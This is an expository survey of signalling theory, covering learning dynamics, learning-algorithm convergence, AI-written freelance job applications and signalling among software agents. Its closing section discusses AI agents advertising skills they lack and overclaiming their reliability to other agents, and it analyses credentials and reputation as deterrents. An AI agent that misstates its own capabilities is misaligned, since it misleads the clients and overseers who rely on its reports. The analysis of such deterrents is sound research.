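Adjustment can also produce the separation that Spence described. Suehiro reviews an experiment by David Cooper, Susan Garvin and John Kagel (1997), in which an established firm with high or low costs chose one of seven prices. A rival then decided whether to enter the market, and a low price could keep it out by suggesting that the firm had low costs.

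At first, high-cost firms chose the second-highest price and low-cost firms the fourth-highest, which were their best choices if the price did not affect whether the rival entered. Rivals learned to enter more often after the higher price. High-cost firms gradually began to copy the low-cost firms, since copying cost them only 36 and gained them 276 if it prevented entry. In one version of the game, the rival preferred to stay out if it could not tell the types apart, and both types settled on the same price after about 48 rounds.

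In another version, the rival preferred to enter if it could not tell whether the firm's costs were high or low. Once high-cost firms had copied the lower price, that price no longer kept the rival out. Low-cost firms then cut their price to the sixth level, where a high-cost firm would lose 38 even without a rival. The fifth level would not have stopped high-cost firms from copying, since they could earn 182 there without a rival and only 168 at their own best price with one. Low-cost firms had therefore reached the least-cost separating outcome, but slowly. After 60 rounds, they chose the sixth price 81 per cent of the time, and only half of the high-cost firms had gone back to their original price.

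Nobody in this process needed to reason about unexpected signals. Low-cost firms tried a lower price because the old one had stopped working.

### Beliefs that come from experience

Theorists have tried to build this kind of learning into the model. In 1997, Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson studied Spence's market as a process in which employers' beliefs about education levels they never see may drift, because employers hire no one with those levels and so can't correct their beliefs.

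Suppose 60 per cent of workers are less able, the education requirement is above 1 unit, and employers' opinion of workers with slightly less education happens to improve. Able workers switch to the lower level and produce 2, which confirms the new opinion, so drift can bring the requirement down to 1 unit. If the requirement falls further, less able workers study too, employers cut the wage, and able workers go back to 1 unit. The least-cost outcome therefore tends to return after drift disrupts it.

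The market does not correct itself if only 10 per cent of workers are less able. Suppose employers come to regard workers with 0.01 units of education as average and offer them 1.9. Both types accept, since the able had been keeping only 1.5 after the cost of education, and employers find that the wage matches average productivity. But if employers' opinion of workers with 0.16 units then rises, the able move to that level, the wage at 0.01 units collapses, and the less able follow. Such a market can keep changing, much as Spence had expected when competition is fierce.

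In models of drift, beliefs change by accident. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Drew Fudenberg and Kevin He, 2018) instead gives senders a reason to try unusual signals. Senders expect to play many times but do not know how receivers will respond, so a patient sender will accept a poor result today to find out whether a signal brings a better response. Types that stand to gain more from a signal try it more often. Receivers see these trials and learn which types tend to make them.

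Fudenberg and He call one type more *compatible* with a signal than another if the signal is strictly the best choice for the first type whenever it is at least tied for best for the second. Receivers who see the signal should consider the more compatible type at least as likely, relative to the other, as it was under the prior. In the breakfast game, any pattern of duels that makes a wimp willing to drink beer makes a surly man strictly prefer it. A stranger who sees beer should therefore think the man is surly with probability at least 0.9, the prior. He does not fight, which rules out the equilibrium in which everyone eats quiche.

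Compatibility requires a more moderate belief than the intuitive criterion does. Suppose workers can choose only 0 or 0.9 units of education, nobody studies, and 60 per cent are less able. The intuitive criterion requires employers to be certain that a worker with 0.9 units is able. Compatibility requires only that they think him at least as likely to be able as the average worker, so they might pay him 1.4. He would earn no less without studying, so an equilibrium in which nobody studies can persist.

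The idea of compatibility also fits Brandts and Holt's results. In their first game, able workers are more compatible with education than less able workers, so employers should give an educated worker a managerial job, and the equilibrium without education fails. In the second game, able workers are not more compatible with education, because if employers assigned jobs at random, less able workers would choose education and able workers would not. Employers therefore have no reason based on compatibility to treat education as a sign of ability, and subjects did reach the equilibrium without education.

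Another way to avoid beliefs without evidence is to make signals noisy, so that receivers sometimes see every possible signal. *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011) found that the noisy version of its game had a single equilibrium, in which types separate and the amount of signalling depends on how common each type is. The paper's laboratory results supported the theory. In the version without noise, subjects sometimes pooled and sometimes separated.

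### Why Bayes' rule is awkward for learning algorithms

Many learning algorithms repeatedly shift probability towards choices that currently have higher payoffs. In ordinary games, mathematicians can often prove that this leads to an equilibrium. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, asked whether it also does so when one player has to interpret the other's signals.

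Signals are hard to learn to read because the receiver's best response depends on a posterior, which is a ratio of probabilities. Suppose two types are equally common and send a certain signal with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003. A receiver who sees the signal thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the first type sent it. If the first probability rises to 0.009, a change of less than one percentage point, that chance becomes three in four. If neither type sends the signal, Bayes' rule gives no posterior. In ordinary games, by contrast, the gain from switching choices changes in proportion to changes in the other player's probabilities.

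The usual proofs rely on conditions about the direction of players' incentives. One of these, the *Minty condition*, requires that the players' combined incentives never point away from the equilibrium, wherever the players start. Sahitaj and colleagues found a very simple signalling game that violates it. Two types are equally common, and each has its own "honest" signal. The sender gets 1.5 for sending the honest signal and 1 if the receiver guesses the type. The receiver gets 1 for a correct guess. Honesty is always best for the sender, who gets at least 1.5 by being honest and at most 1 by lying.

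Now suppose both types lie and the receiver reads each signal as a sign of the other type. Each type would gain 0.5 by becoming honest, which makes a total pull of 1 towards the equilibrium. But the receiver would lose 1 at each of the two signals by trusting it, which makes a pull of 2 away from the equilibrium. The combined incentives point away from the equilibrium, so the standard proof fails. Learning can still succeed, because the senders become honest anyway and the receiver eventually trusts their signals.

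### Strict equilibria attract learners nearby

Sahitaj and colleagues therefore looked at what happens close to an equilibrium. They call an equilibrium *strict* if each type would lose by sending any other signal and the receiver would lose by giving any other response to any signal. In Spence's example, a separating equilibrium at exactly 1 unit is not strict, because less able workers are indifferent between studying and not studying. An equilibrium at 1.01 units is strict for the workers. No semi-separating equilibrium can be strict, since people randomise only when they are indifferent.

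An equilibrium is *variationally stable* if the players' combined incentives point back towards it from anywhere close enough. The paper's main theorem is that an equilibrium in which senders use every signal is variationally stable if and only if it is strict. When it is strict, two standard families of algorithm, mirror descent and dual averaging, converge to it if they start close enough.

The proof compares two quantities. Let δ be the smallest loss that any player would suffer from a wrong choice at the equilibrium, and let *L* bound how quickly the incentives can change as strategies move away from it. Incentives point back to the equilibrium whenever the distance from it, measured by adding up all the differences in probability, is less than

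δ/(2*L*).

For the receiver, *L* contains a term divided by the probability of the rarest type. In the game above, δ is 1 and *L* is 4, so the guarantee covers distances below 1/8. The probabilities of all the wrong choices must therefore total less than about 6 per cent. If one type made up 1 per cent of senders, the limit would be about 0.1 per cent. A rare type makes the guarantee very weak, though algorithms may well succeed from further away.

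The theorem also leaves out much of what makes Spence's model difficult. The paper's games have as many signals as types, so a strict equilibrium that uses every signal has to be separating. The theorem therefore does not cover a market with many unused education levels or one in which everybody pools. The paper proves that average play approaches the equilibrium from any starting point, but only for a class of games in which each type prefers its honest signal whatever the receiver does. Spence's market does not meet this condition, because less able workers would imitate able ones if employers rewarded it enough.

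### Where four algorithms ended up

The experiments covered more ground than the theorem. Sahitaj and colleagues tested four algorithms:

- *Projected gradient ascent* adds to the probability of choices that pay more, then adjusts the probabilities so that they add up to one.
- *Online mirror ascent* multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the payoff.
- *Optimistic mirror ascent* does the same but takes an extra step in advance, as if the latest payoffs were about to repeat.
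- *Proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, estimates what pays from 512 sampled plays per round. The other three receive exact expected payoffs.

Each algorithm played each game from 50 starting points near a chosen equilibrium and 50 random starting points. In games with a single strict equilibrium, all four algorithms reached it in essentially every run.

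In one game based on Spence's model, employers paid each worker a wage of 0 or 2. Signalling cost able workers 1 and less able workers 3, and 60 per cent of workers were able. Employers gained by paying 2 to able workers and 0 to the rest. In the separating equilibrium, only able workers signal, and they keep 1 after the cost of signalling while less able workers get 0. In the pooling equilibrium, nobody signals and employers pay everyone 2 because most workers are able.

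Every run converged, usually within 15 rounds from a random start, but which equilibrium the players reached depended on the starting point. With these payoffs, less able workers never gain by signalling, so they soon stop. If more than a third of able workers are signalling at that point, most workers who do not signal are less able. Employers then move towards paying the low wage to workers without the signal, which gives more of the able workers a reason to signal. If fewer than a third are signalling, employers move towards paying the high wage to workers without the signal, and signalling eventually stops. The paper does not report how many runs ended in each equilibrium.

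Both types would prefer the pooling equilibrium, but the algorithms cannot compare whole equilibria. The intuitive criterion would not rule out either equilibrium in this version. The pooling equilibrium passes because an able worker gets 2 in it and could get at most 1 by signalling. The separating equilibrium passes because it uses both signals, so there is no unexpected signal to interpret.

Learning algorithms can also require off-path beliefs. Mirror ascent keeps every signal's probability above zero, so Bayes' rule always applies, however rarely the signal appears. Under projected gradient ascent, a signal's probability can reach zero, so the experimenters had to supply a belief and chose the prior.

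The algorithms did worst in a one-round version of the reputation game, in which a weak firm sometimes fights to look tough. In its only equilibrium, which is semi-separating, weak firms fight two-thirds of the time, and a rival that sees a fight stays in the market two-thirds of the time. Optimistic mirror ascent reached this equilibrium in all 100 runs, and the other three algorithms never did. Their strategies kept changing, for much the same reason that Spence's market cycles when employers look only at their latest hires. If weak firms fight too often, rivals stop backing down, so weak firms fight less, and fighting becomes convincing again. The optimistic method's extra step seems to damp these changes.

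A four-type version of the same game gave similar results but took far longer. Optimistic runs that started near the equilibrium reached it in 6,033 to 10,630 rounds, compared with a median of about 40 in the two-type game. From random starts, 82 per cent converged within 12,000 rounds. The other algorithms again failed in every run.

### Learning to communicate with free messages

Signals in Spence's model are costly, but researchers have also studied whether learning algorithms can give meaning to costless messages. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2018), a sender sees one of several states and chooses a signal, and a receiver tries to guess the state. Both earn a reward if the guess is right, and both make each choice with a probability proportional to its past rewards. Earlier work had shown that with two states and two signals, they always develop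 a perfect code. With more states and signals, they can settle permanently on a flawed code, such as one that uses two signals for the same state and one signal for two others.

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) give the sender and receiver different learning abilities. The sender uses Q-learning, a simple reinforcement method that keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message in each state. The receiver knows the sender's current strategy and chooses the best response to it. Their example is a rental platform that suggests prices to hosts. The platform's algorithm learns from what hosts do, while hosts learn how far to trust it.

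In the paper's main example, if both sides want the same thing, any outcome the algorithm settles on achieves at least 98 per cent of the possible gain from communication, even if the messages mean nothing at first. The remaining loss comes from experimentation. Because the algorithm sometimes sends a random message, a sensible receiver discounts all messages slightly. The algorithm responds by exaggerating, and messages about extreme states begin to merge.

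Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does, the best equilibrium conveys only coarse information, such as "low" or "high". Calvano and colleagues proved that in this case the algorithm never settles on any such equilibrium. In their simulations it groups high states together but keeps changing its messages for the lower ones. In each low state the algorithm gains by sending the message used for the state just above, the receiver adjusts, and the exaggeration starts again. At any moment the messages still reveal nearly everything about the low states, and both sides do better than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. The result depends on the receiver keeping up with every change, and one who learned more slowly could be misled.

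Free messages can convey information here because the action the sender wants from the receiver depends on the state. An adviser who wants a price 5 dollars too high still wants a lower price for a bad room than for a good one. In Spence's market every worker wants the highest wage, whatever his ability, so employers could not learn from a free message who is able.

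## AI-written job applications as a test of the model, 2023–2026

An applicant who writes a cover letter for a particular job has to read the advertisement and think about the task. If that effort comes more easily to people who can do the job, a well-tailored letter can be a signal in Spence's sense. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the writing tools that followed it let everybody produce such letters with little effort.

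A signal can survive a fall in its cost. If a tool cut both types' costs in Spence's example to a tenth, a requirement ten times as high would separate them just as well. Separation fails if the tool removes the difference in cost between the types, or if even the best possible letter costs too little to deter the less able. For example, if letter quality cannot exceed 5 units, the best letter costs a less able applicant only 0.5 at a tenth of the old cost, so he will send one to get a raise of 1.

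### What a tailored letter was worth on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used internal records from Freelancer.com, a platform where employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of 30 to 250 dollars, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to them.

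A language model scored each proposal from 0 to 18 by answering nine questions, such as whether the writer had read the job post and understood the task. The questions about tailoring counted double. A near-copy of another proposal by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying.

The records from before ChatGPT fit Spence's model well. The same worker scored higher on proposals he spent longer writing, and workers who spent longer on their proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers favoured tailored proposals but showed no significant preference for general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone.

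The figures below compare the periods before and after ChatGPT. Most of the post-ChatGPT figures cover jobs posted from late March 2024 onward. Each dollar value is the price cut that would raise a worker's chance of being hired as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality would.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Value of better tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Value of a better reputation on the platform | $27.96 | $46.24 |
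| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time spent on a proposal | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |

The value of tailoring fell by 42 per cent because tailoring scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with five stars. The scores varied more than before, so the fall was not due to all the letters looking the same. The time a worker spent on a letter still predicted success almost as strongly as before, but employers could not see it and could no longer infer it from the letter. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on average.

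Galdin and Silbert also used a simulation to estimate what would happen if employers could learn nothing from letters. They modelled the market before ChatGPT, inferred workers' abilities from their prices and effort, and then removed the letters. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth of ability were hired 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Abler workers tended to have higher costs of doing the job, so they lost out when they could compete only on price. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers gained slightly because the lower wages more than made up for the weaker hires.

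The simulation assumes Spence's mechanism, since it treats effort as easier for abler workers and uses that difference to infer ability. It also models a more extreme case than had occurred by 2024, when employers still placed some value on tailored applications.

### The launch of an AI letter writer

On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com introduced the AI Bid Writer, which produces a tailored cover letter with one click. Only workers on certain membership plans could use it, and employers could not tell who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post.

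One study compared how cover letters changed among workers with and without access to an AI writing tool. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained most. Those whose earlier letters were one standard deviation better than average gained about half as much as the average worker, so the tool narrowed the differences in letter quality that employers had been relying on.

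Employers on the platform often message a few applicants before choosing one. After the launch, the link between tailoring a letter and getting such a message weakened by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and a job offer disappeared. The link with messages weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool and by 36 per cent for letters written without it, so applicants who still wrote their own letters also got less credit for tailoring them. Employers who had hired recently reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, and other employers reduced it by just over a quarter.

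The 52 per cent figure comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, so the fall may reflect AI writing in general and not just this tool.

Employers turned to workers' records instead. The link between a worker's reputation and getting a message from an employer became 22 per cent stronger, although reputation did not clearly matter more for the final offer. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that employers valued reputation more, though part of that increase may be because employers had twice as many applications to sort through.

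Cui and colleagues found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or completed work, or in the prices workers asked for. This suggests that reputation made up for some of the lost information, at least in the first five months. But these overall figures could stay the same even if established workers took jobs from able newcomers. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything employers could see about a worker apart from the letter explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, which would make reputation a poor substitute for the letter.

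### When weaker applicants adopt first

Several theoretical papers from 2026 examine when AI makes a signal uninformative and when it only changes the cost of sending it. Their conclusions follow from assumptions about signalling costs, not from hiring data.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, starts with the price of the tool. An applicant of type *i* can write a letter of quality *q* unaided at a cost of κᵢ per unit. He can also pay a membership fee *F* and then a price *p* for each unit the tool produces, plus his own effort εᵢ in editing it. As long as the tool can handle the whole letter and editing is cheaper than writing, the cost is whichever is less:

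Cᵢ(*q*) = min{κᵢ*q*, *F* + (*p* + εᵢ)*q*}.

This example uses Spence's costs for unaided writing, 1 per unit of quality for less able applicants and 0.5 for able ones. It assumes an AI tool with a joining fee of 0.36 and no charge for use. Editing the tool's output takes effort of 0.1 per unit for less able applicants and 0.05 for able ones. A less able applicant therefore saves 0.9 per unit and recovers the fee at a quality of 0.4, while an able applicant saves 0.45 per unit and recovers it at 0.8. At quality levels between 0.4 and 0.8, less able applicants use the tool and able applicants write unaided.

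| Quality of letter | Cost to less able | Cost to able | Able applicant's advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 4.0 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 6.4 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

The single-crossing condition now fails over part of the range of letter quality, because improving a letter from 0.4 to 0.5 costs a less able applicant 0.01 and an able one 0.05.

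This can sustain a pooling equilibrium. If 30 per cent of applicants are less able and everyone submits a letter of quality 0.4, employers pay the average of 1.7. Under the D1 rule, employers attribute an unexpected signal to the type most willing to send it. This rules out such a pool in Spence's original market, where able applicants are more willing to write a slightly better letter and would be recognised by it. Here the less able are more willing, so employers who follow D1 treat a slightly better letter as evidence of lower ability. An able applicant would need a letter of quality above 4 to prove his ability. That would cost him at least 0.36 more than the shared letter but raise his wage by only 0.3, so he stays in the pool.

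D1 also allows a separating equilibrium in this market, but Vaccari assumes that applicants pool because both types prefer it. To separate, able applicants would need a letter of quality 6.4, which would cost a less able applicant 1, the whole value of the raise. Separating would cost an able applicant 0.68, including the fee, compared with 0.5 before the tool existed. Vaccari shows that the extra writing and computing can outweigh the effort the tool saves, so AI can make signalling more wasteful even when employers still learn everyone's ability.

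Pooling depends on the membership fee, which delays adoption by able applicants. Without the fee, both types would use the tool from the first unit, and able applicants' costs would again be half those of less able applicants at every quality. Vaccari finds that providers competing with the same technology would drop the fee and charge only the cost of computing, and that letters would then reveal ability. But if developing a tool is expensive, the market may support only one provider, which can keep the fee.

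The AI Bid Writer was priced much like the tool in this example, with a monthly membership and no extra charge for use. But Cui and colleagues found that, among workers with access, those who used it had previously written letters about as well tailored as the letters of those who did not. Weaker writers gained more from the tool, but there is no clear sign that they adopted it first.

### How a supervised trial restores separation

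Vaccari then adds a second signal that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised trial task. Suppose a unit of trial work costs a less able applicant 1 and an able one 0.25, and employers cap how much each applicant can do. As with a cap on education in Spence's market, everyone in a pool has to do the maximum, because otherwise an able applicant could stand out by doing slightly more.

In the market above, the result depends on this maximum:

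- Up to 0.3 units, the pool survives. The letter and the trial together cost a less able applicant at most 0.7, which is what he gains by being paid the average.
- Between 0.3 and 0.6 units, some of the less able drop out, and the equilibrium is semi-separating. At 0.5 units, about a quarter of them stay in the pool and its wage rises to 1.9.
- From 0.6 units, all of the less able drop out and the types separate.
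- From 1 unit, the trial alone deters the less able, at a cost to the able of 0.25. Nobody needs an impressive letter, whatever the tool costs.

These limits apply when the price is fixed. A provider that can change its tool and fee may respond to more trial work by selling to less able applicants instead of able ones, and employers may then learn less than before.

A take-home test lacks the supervision that makes the trial work. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) derives conditions under which AI makes good and weak candidates' tests look identical. This always happens with a test of only routine work once AI is capable enough. The paper concludes that employers who have abandoned take-home tests are right to worry, but only if the tests stay as they are. AI may also help people learn faster, so the paper finds that tests would permanently stop distinguishing candidates only if AI improved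 faster than it improved its users.

### When applicants can buy the work itself

In Vaccari's model, applicants differ in how much editing they have to do. In *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), everyone can instead buy finished work at the same price. Employers see a worker's total output but not how much of it he bought. Only the work he does himself builds skill that employers will value later.

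In Spence's example, a less able worker produces a unit of the signal at a cost of 1, and an able worker at a cost of 0.5. If the less able worker can buy units for 0.8 each, the raise of 1 covers 1.25 units, so able workers now have to submit 1.25 units instead of 1 to distinguish themselves. They still produce their own, so their cost rises from 0.5 to 0.625. As the price falls towards 0.5, the requirement rises towards 2 units and able workers do up to twice as much work as before.

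Below a price of 0.5, able workers also find it cheaper to buy the signal than to work for it. At a price of 0.4, less able workers could afford 2.5 units, so able workers buy 2.5 units. This costs them 1 and leaves them with 1, which is what less able workers get without signalling. The signal still separates the types, but nobody gains from sending it.

Effort stops less abruptly in Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, because each further unit of output takes more effort than the last. Workers in the middle do some of the work and buy the rest. The strongest buy nothing and work harder than before unless bought output is very cheap. As its price approaches zero, everyone's effort falls to zero.

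Whether a drop in effort is harmful depends on how high effort was to begin with. Before AI, workers in this model work more than the benefit to their future skill justifies because they are trying to stand out, so some reduction is an improvement. AI does harm when buying its output is so cheap that workers skip practice that would have been worth the effort. In education, where a submitted essay has no value to anyone else, Cetemen and Ozdenoren prove that no student gains from AI in the separating equilibrium. If the work is useful in itself, cheap enough AI makes both workers and society better off.

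Effort also stops determining the signal if workers can sell their own output elsewhere. When AI is abundant, workers can buy and sell output at the same price. A worker can then submit any amount he likes, however much he produces himself, and an extra hour of work earns him only the market price of what he makes. He ignores the skill he would gain from that work, so he tends to practise too little.

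### Why selection falls back on credentials

The employers that Cui and colleagues studied gave more weight to work histories when letters became less informative. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show that this can be the best response even for an employer who can choose any hiring rule. In their model, the employer sees credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from reports, such as letters or take-home assignments. Applicants can exaggerate at a cost, and some are much better at it than others. Among people with the same credentials, this skill is unrelated to how well they would do the job.

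For example, suppose good applicants have a true quality of 2 and weak ones 1, and each person will exaggerate by up to some personal limit to get the job. If everyone's limit is 10, good applicants can report up to 12 and weak ones up to 11, so an employer who asks for a report of 11.5 gets all the good applicants and none of the weak ones. The employer can still tell them apart when everyone exaggerates, as long as everyone has the same limit.

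If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 10, an employer who asks for a report of 2 gets all the good applicants but also 90 per cent of the weak ones. Asking for 11.5 still excludes every weak applicant, but only one good applicant in twenty can now reach it. If the limits range up to 100, asking for 2 lets in 99 per cent of weak applicants, and asking for 101.5, which excludes them all, admits only one good applicant in 200.

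Qian and Yu prove that no possible rule, including a randomized one, avoids this problem. As applicants vary more in their skill at exaggerating, the benefit of using reports shrinks towards zero, and the best rule comes to select almost the same people as credentials alone would. They call this *strategic feature collapse*. The result describes a limit and does not show how close real hiring is to it.

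Reports keep some value before the limit. Qian and Yu propose admitting people with strong credentials directly and letting some others try to meet a very demanding report requirement. The few who meet it can be better than the weakest people a credentials-only rule would admit. This captures nearly all of the remaining benefit without making everyone write reports. An employer who ignores applicants' effort may keep asking everyone for letters that no longer affect who gets hired, and that effort can use up almost the whole value of the job to the applicants.

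The result assumes that skill at exaggerating is unrelated to ability. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker writers most, which would break this assumption. But some advantages are probably unrelated to ability. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that automated screeners show this preference regardless of the candidate's quality, so an applicant may benefit just from picking the right model.

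### When checking applicants costs money

Employers can also investigate applicants themselves, but they have to choose which ones. *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account, describes a September 2026 paper on this choice by Itai Ashlagi, Ramesh Johari, Jon Kleinberg and Anushka Murthy. In their model, the employer sees each applicant's experience and a letter, and can pay for a full evaluation that reveals whether the person suits the job. Ashlagi and his coauthors assume that AI makes letters less informative, whereas Qian and Yu derive this loss of information from applicants' choices.

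If an evaluation costs 3 and a suitable hire is worth 10 to the employer, evaluating an applicant is worthwhile when he has at least a 30 per cent chance of being suitable. Suppose 40 per cent of experienced applicants and 25 per cent of inexperienced ones are suitable, and that 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 40 per cent of unsuitable ones write good letters. A good letter then raises an inexperienced applicant's chance from 25 to 40 per cent, so the employer evaluates him. Once everyone has a good letter, his chance stays at 25 per cent, and the employer ignores him but still evaluates experienced applicants. Suitable applicants without experience lose most, because a good letter was their only way to overcome their group's average.

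The employer's choice can also be bad for society. If a suitable job is worth another 5 to the person who gets it, evaluation is worthwhile overall when the chance of a suitable match is above 3/15, or 20 per cent. The inexperienced applicant's chance is above that level, but the employer ignores the applicant's gain and so does not pay for the evaluation.

The paper's remedy is a cheap test before the full evaluation, such as a work sample or a short structured interview. If the test were as informative as the letter used to be, half of the inexperienced applicants would pass, and 40 per cent of those who passed would be suitable. Evaluating someone who passed would bring the employer an expected profit of 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1. Since only half would pass, testing an applicant is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.5. AI must not be able to take the test for the applicant, or the test will lose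 its value as the letter did.

### When assistance makes ability easier to see

AI can also help good applicants show what they can do. Cui and colleagues cite research by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton on a tool that mainly corrected spelling and grammar in jobseekers' résumés. The tool raised their chances of being hired without making employers less satisfied. If poor spelling had been hiding some applicants' ability, correcting it gave employers better information. This result fits badly with the idea that writing matters only because it takes effort, and Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that it conflicts with their own account. Both findings may be right, because correcting a programmer's spelling removes errors unrelated to programming, whereas a fully generated letter no longer shows that he has read the job post.

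The effect of generative AI depends on whom it helps most. Suppose an able applicant's pitch would score 7 unaided and a less able applicant's would score 5. A tool that adds 1 to the first and 3 to the second erases the difference, while one that adds 3 to the first and 1 to the second doubles it. Bo Cowgill, who has studied this question in experiments with two colleagues, explains in Empiricrafting's podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can either make signals more alike or reveal differences in skill more clearly. The experiments show that AI can make screening less accurate, but Qian and Yu note that Cowgill and his colleagues also allow for improvement, depending on how AI changes the signals of people with different expertise.

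Freelancer.com's AI tool helped the weakest writers most, but stronger writers spent longer editing its drafts. Workers sent more than three-quarters of AI-written letters within a minute. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual editing, his chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of 0.44 per cent. Editing may therefore have become a new way to stand out. But Cui and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal, since workers may take more trouble over the jobs that suit them best.

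## Signalling among artificial agents, 2016–2026

Software can act as the applicant, the employer or both. Researchers first studied communication between small programs that learned from scratch, and more recently they have put agents built on large language models into simulated markets. Few of these experiments meet the two conditions under which Spence's argument applies: the agents know something about themselves that others don't, and a misleading signal costs more than an honest one.

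### Agents that invent their own messages

In research on *emergent communication*, agents begin with random behaviour and a set of meaningless symbols. Typically, one agent sees something that another needs to know. The agents earn rewards for succeeding at a task, and the symbols may acquire meaning as they learn. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, describe the communication channels in this work as usually costless. They set the cost of a message to zero in their own experiments and left costly signalling to future work.

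Lowe and colleagues found that agents can appear to communicate when they do not. In some of their games, an agent's messages predicted its own next move but had no effect on the other agent. They call the first property *positive signalling* and the missing property, an effect on the listener, *positive listening*. The equivalent in Spence's market would be a diploma that only able workers hold and every employer ignores. Workers would soon stop paying for it, but an agent whose messages are free loses nothing by continuing to send them.

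Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, matches the terms of game theory with those of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards:

| Signalling games | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Type | A hidden parameter of the agent's task |
| Prior | The distribution from which training draws tasks |
| Costly signal | A communication action that uses up a resource |
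| Separating equilibrium | A protocol that reveals the type |
| Pooling equilibrium | A protocol that hides the type |

The resource, which has to cost some types more than others, might be bandwidth, time or the chance to do something else.

Garrido-Merchán classes the best-known systems of 2016 and 2017 as cheap talk, in which messages are free, and illustrates this with a small example. One agent sees whether the world is in state A or B, each equally likely, and another has to guess. Both earn 1 for a correct guess, so they average 0.5 without messages and 1 with a shared code. But two opposite codes work equally well, so agents from separate training runs may not understand each other. In another equilibrium, the second agent ignores the messages, so a training run that ends this way has not necessarily malfunctioned.

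Garrido-Merchán also quantifies Crawford and Sobel's result that free messages convey only coarse information when the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does. If the state is a number between 0 and 1 and the actions they want differ by *b*, the sender can distinguish at most *N* ranges of the state in equilibrium, where *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. That allows three ranges if *b* is 0.05, two if it is 0.1 and only one, which conveys no information, if it is 0.25. Garrido-Merchán calls this a hard limit that no agent design can exceed, but it does not apply to a protocol that never settles down, like the one Calvano and colleagues simulated.

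Language models already share a language, so they don't need to invent a code. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small models play ten rounds of simple two-choice games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent could send the other one sentence before every round. Agents changed their choice between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Much of the difference came from two models that switched almost every round when they could not talk.

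Free messages therefore changed these agents' behaviour and also raised average payoffs. But both players saw the same payoffs and neither had a hidden type, so the experiment does not show whether an agent can use free messages to prove its ability.

### Advertising a skill to other agents

Agents increasingly delegate work to agents that other people built. Two common standards for this are Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. An agent that follows them can publish a list of its skills and how to use them, but the list does not include how often the agent succeeds. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, argues that this recreates Akerlof's used-car market, because reliable and unreliable agents can publish the same advertisement.

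Errors also accumulate when agents pass work along. If three agents in a chain are each right 85 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only about 61 per cent of the time.

Mittal's model has two types of agent. Let *g* be what an agent gains if others take it for reliable instead of unreliable. Free claims cannot separate the types, for the same reason that they fail in Spence's market. Now suppose that agents can earn a credential by passing a test. It costs a reliable agent *c*ᴴ and an unreliable one *c* more than that. The types separate if

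*c*ᴴ ≤ *g* and *c*ᴴ + *c* > *g*.

These are Spence's two incentive constraints, with the credential in place of education.

A worker's type is fixed in Spence's model, but an agent's owner can change its type by spending more on it. If claims of reliability are free, a more reliable agent earns no more than any other, so owners spend nothing on reliability and the whole market becomes unreliable. If a credential separates the types, an owner will pay up to *g* − *c*ᴴ to make an agent reliable. Mittal's simulation illustrates both outcomes, but it uses no language model and follows the theory's assumptions, so it is not evidence about real agents.

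A client could deter false claims by giving the agent a task with a known answer before trusting it with real work. An independent tester could also publish a signed record of the agent's results, which others could check by repeating the test. Reputation can add to the deterrent, unless the agent can start again under a new name and so lose nothing. By Mittal's rough formula, an agent that puts a weight of 0.9 on each following period and has a 20 per cent chance of detection per period would lose about 1.8 times *g* by overclaiming. At a 10 per cent chance, the loss is 0.9 times *g*, which is not enough to deter overclaiming on its own.

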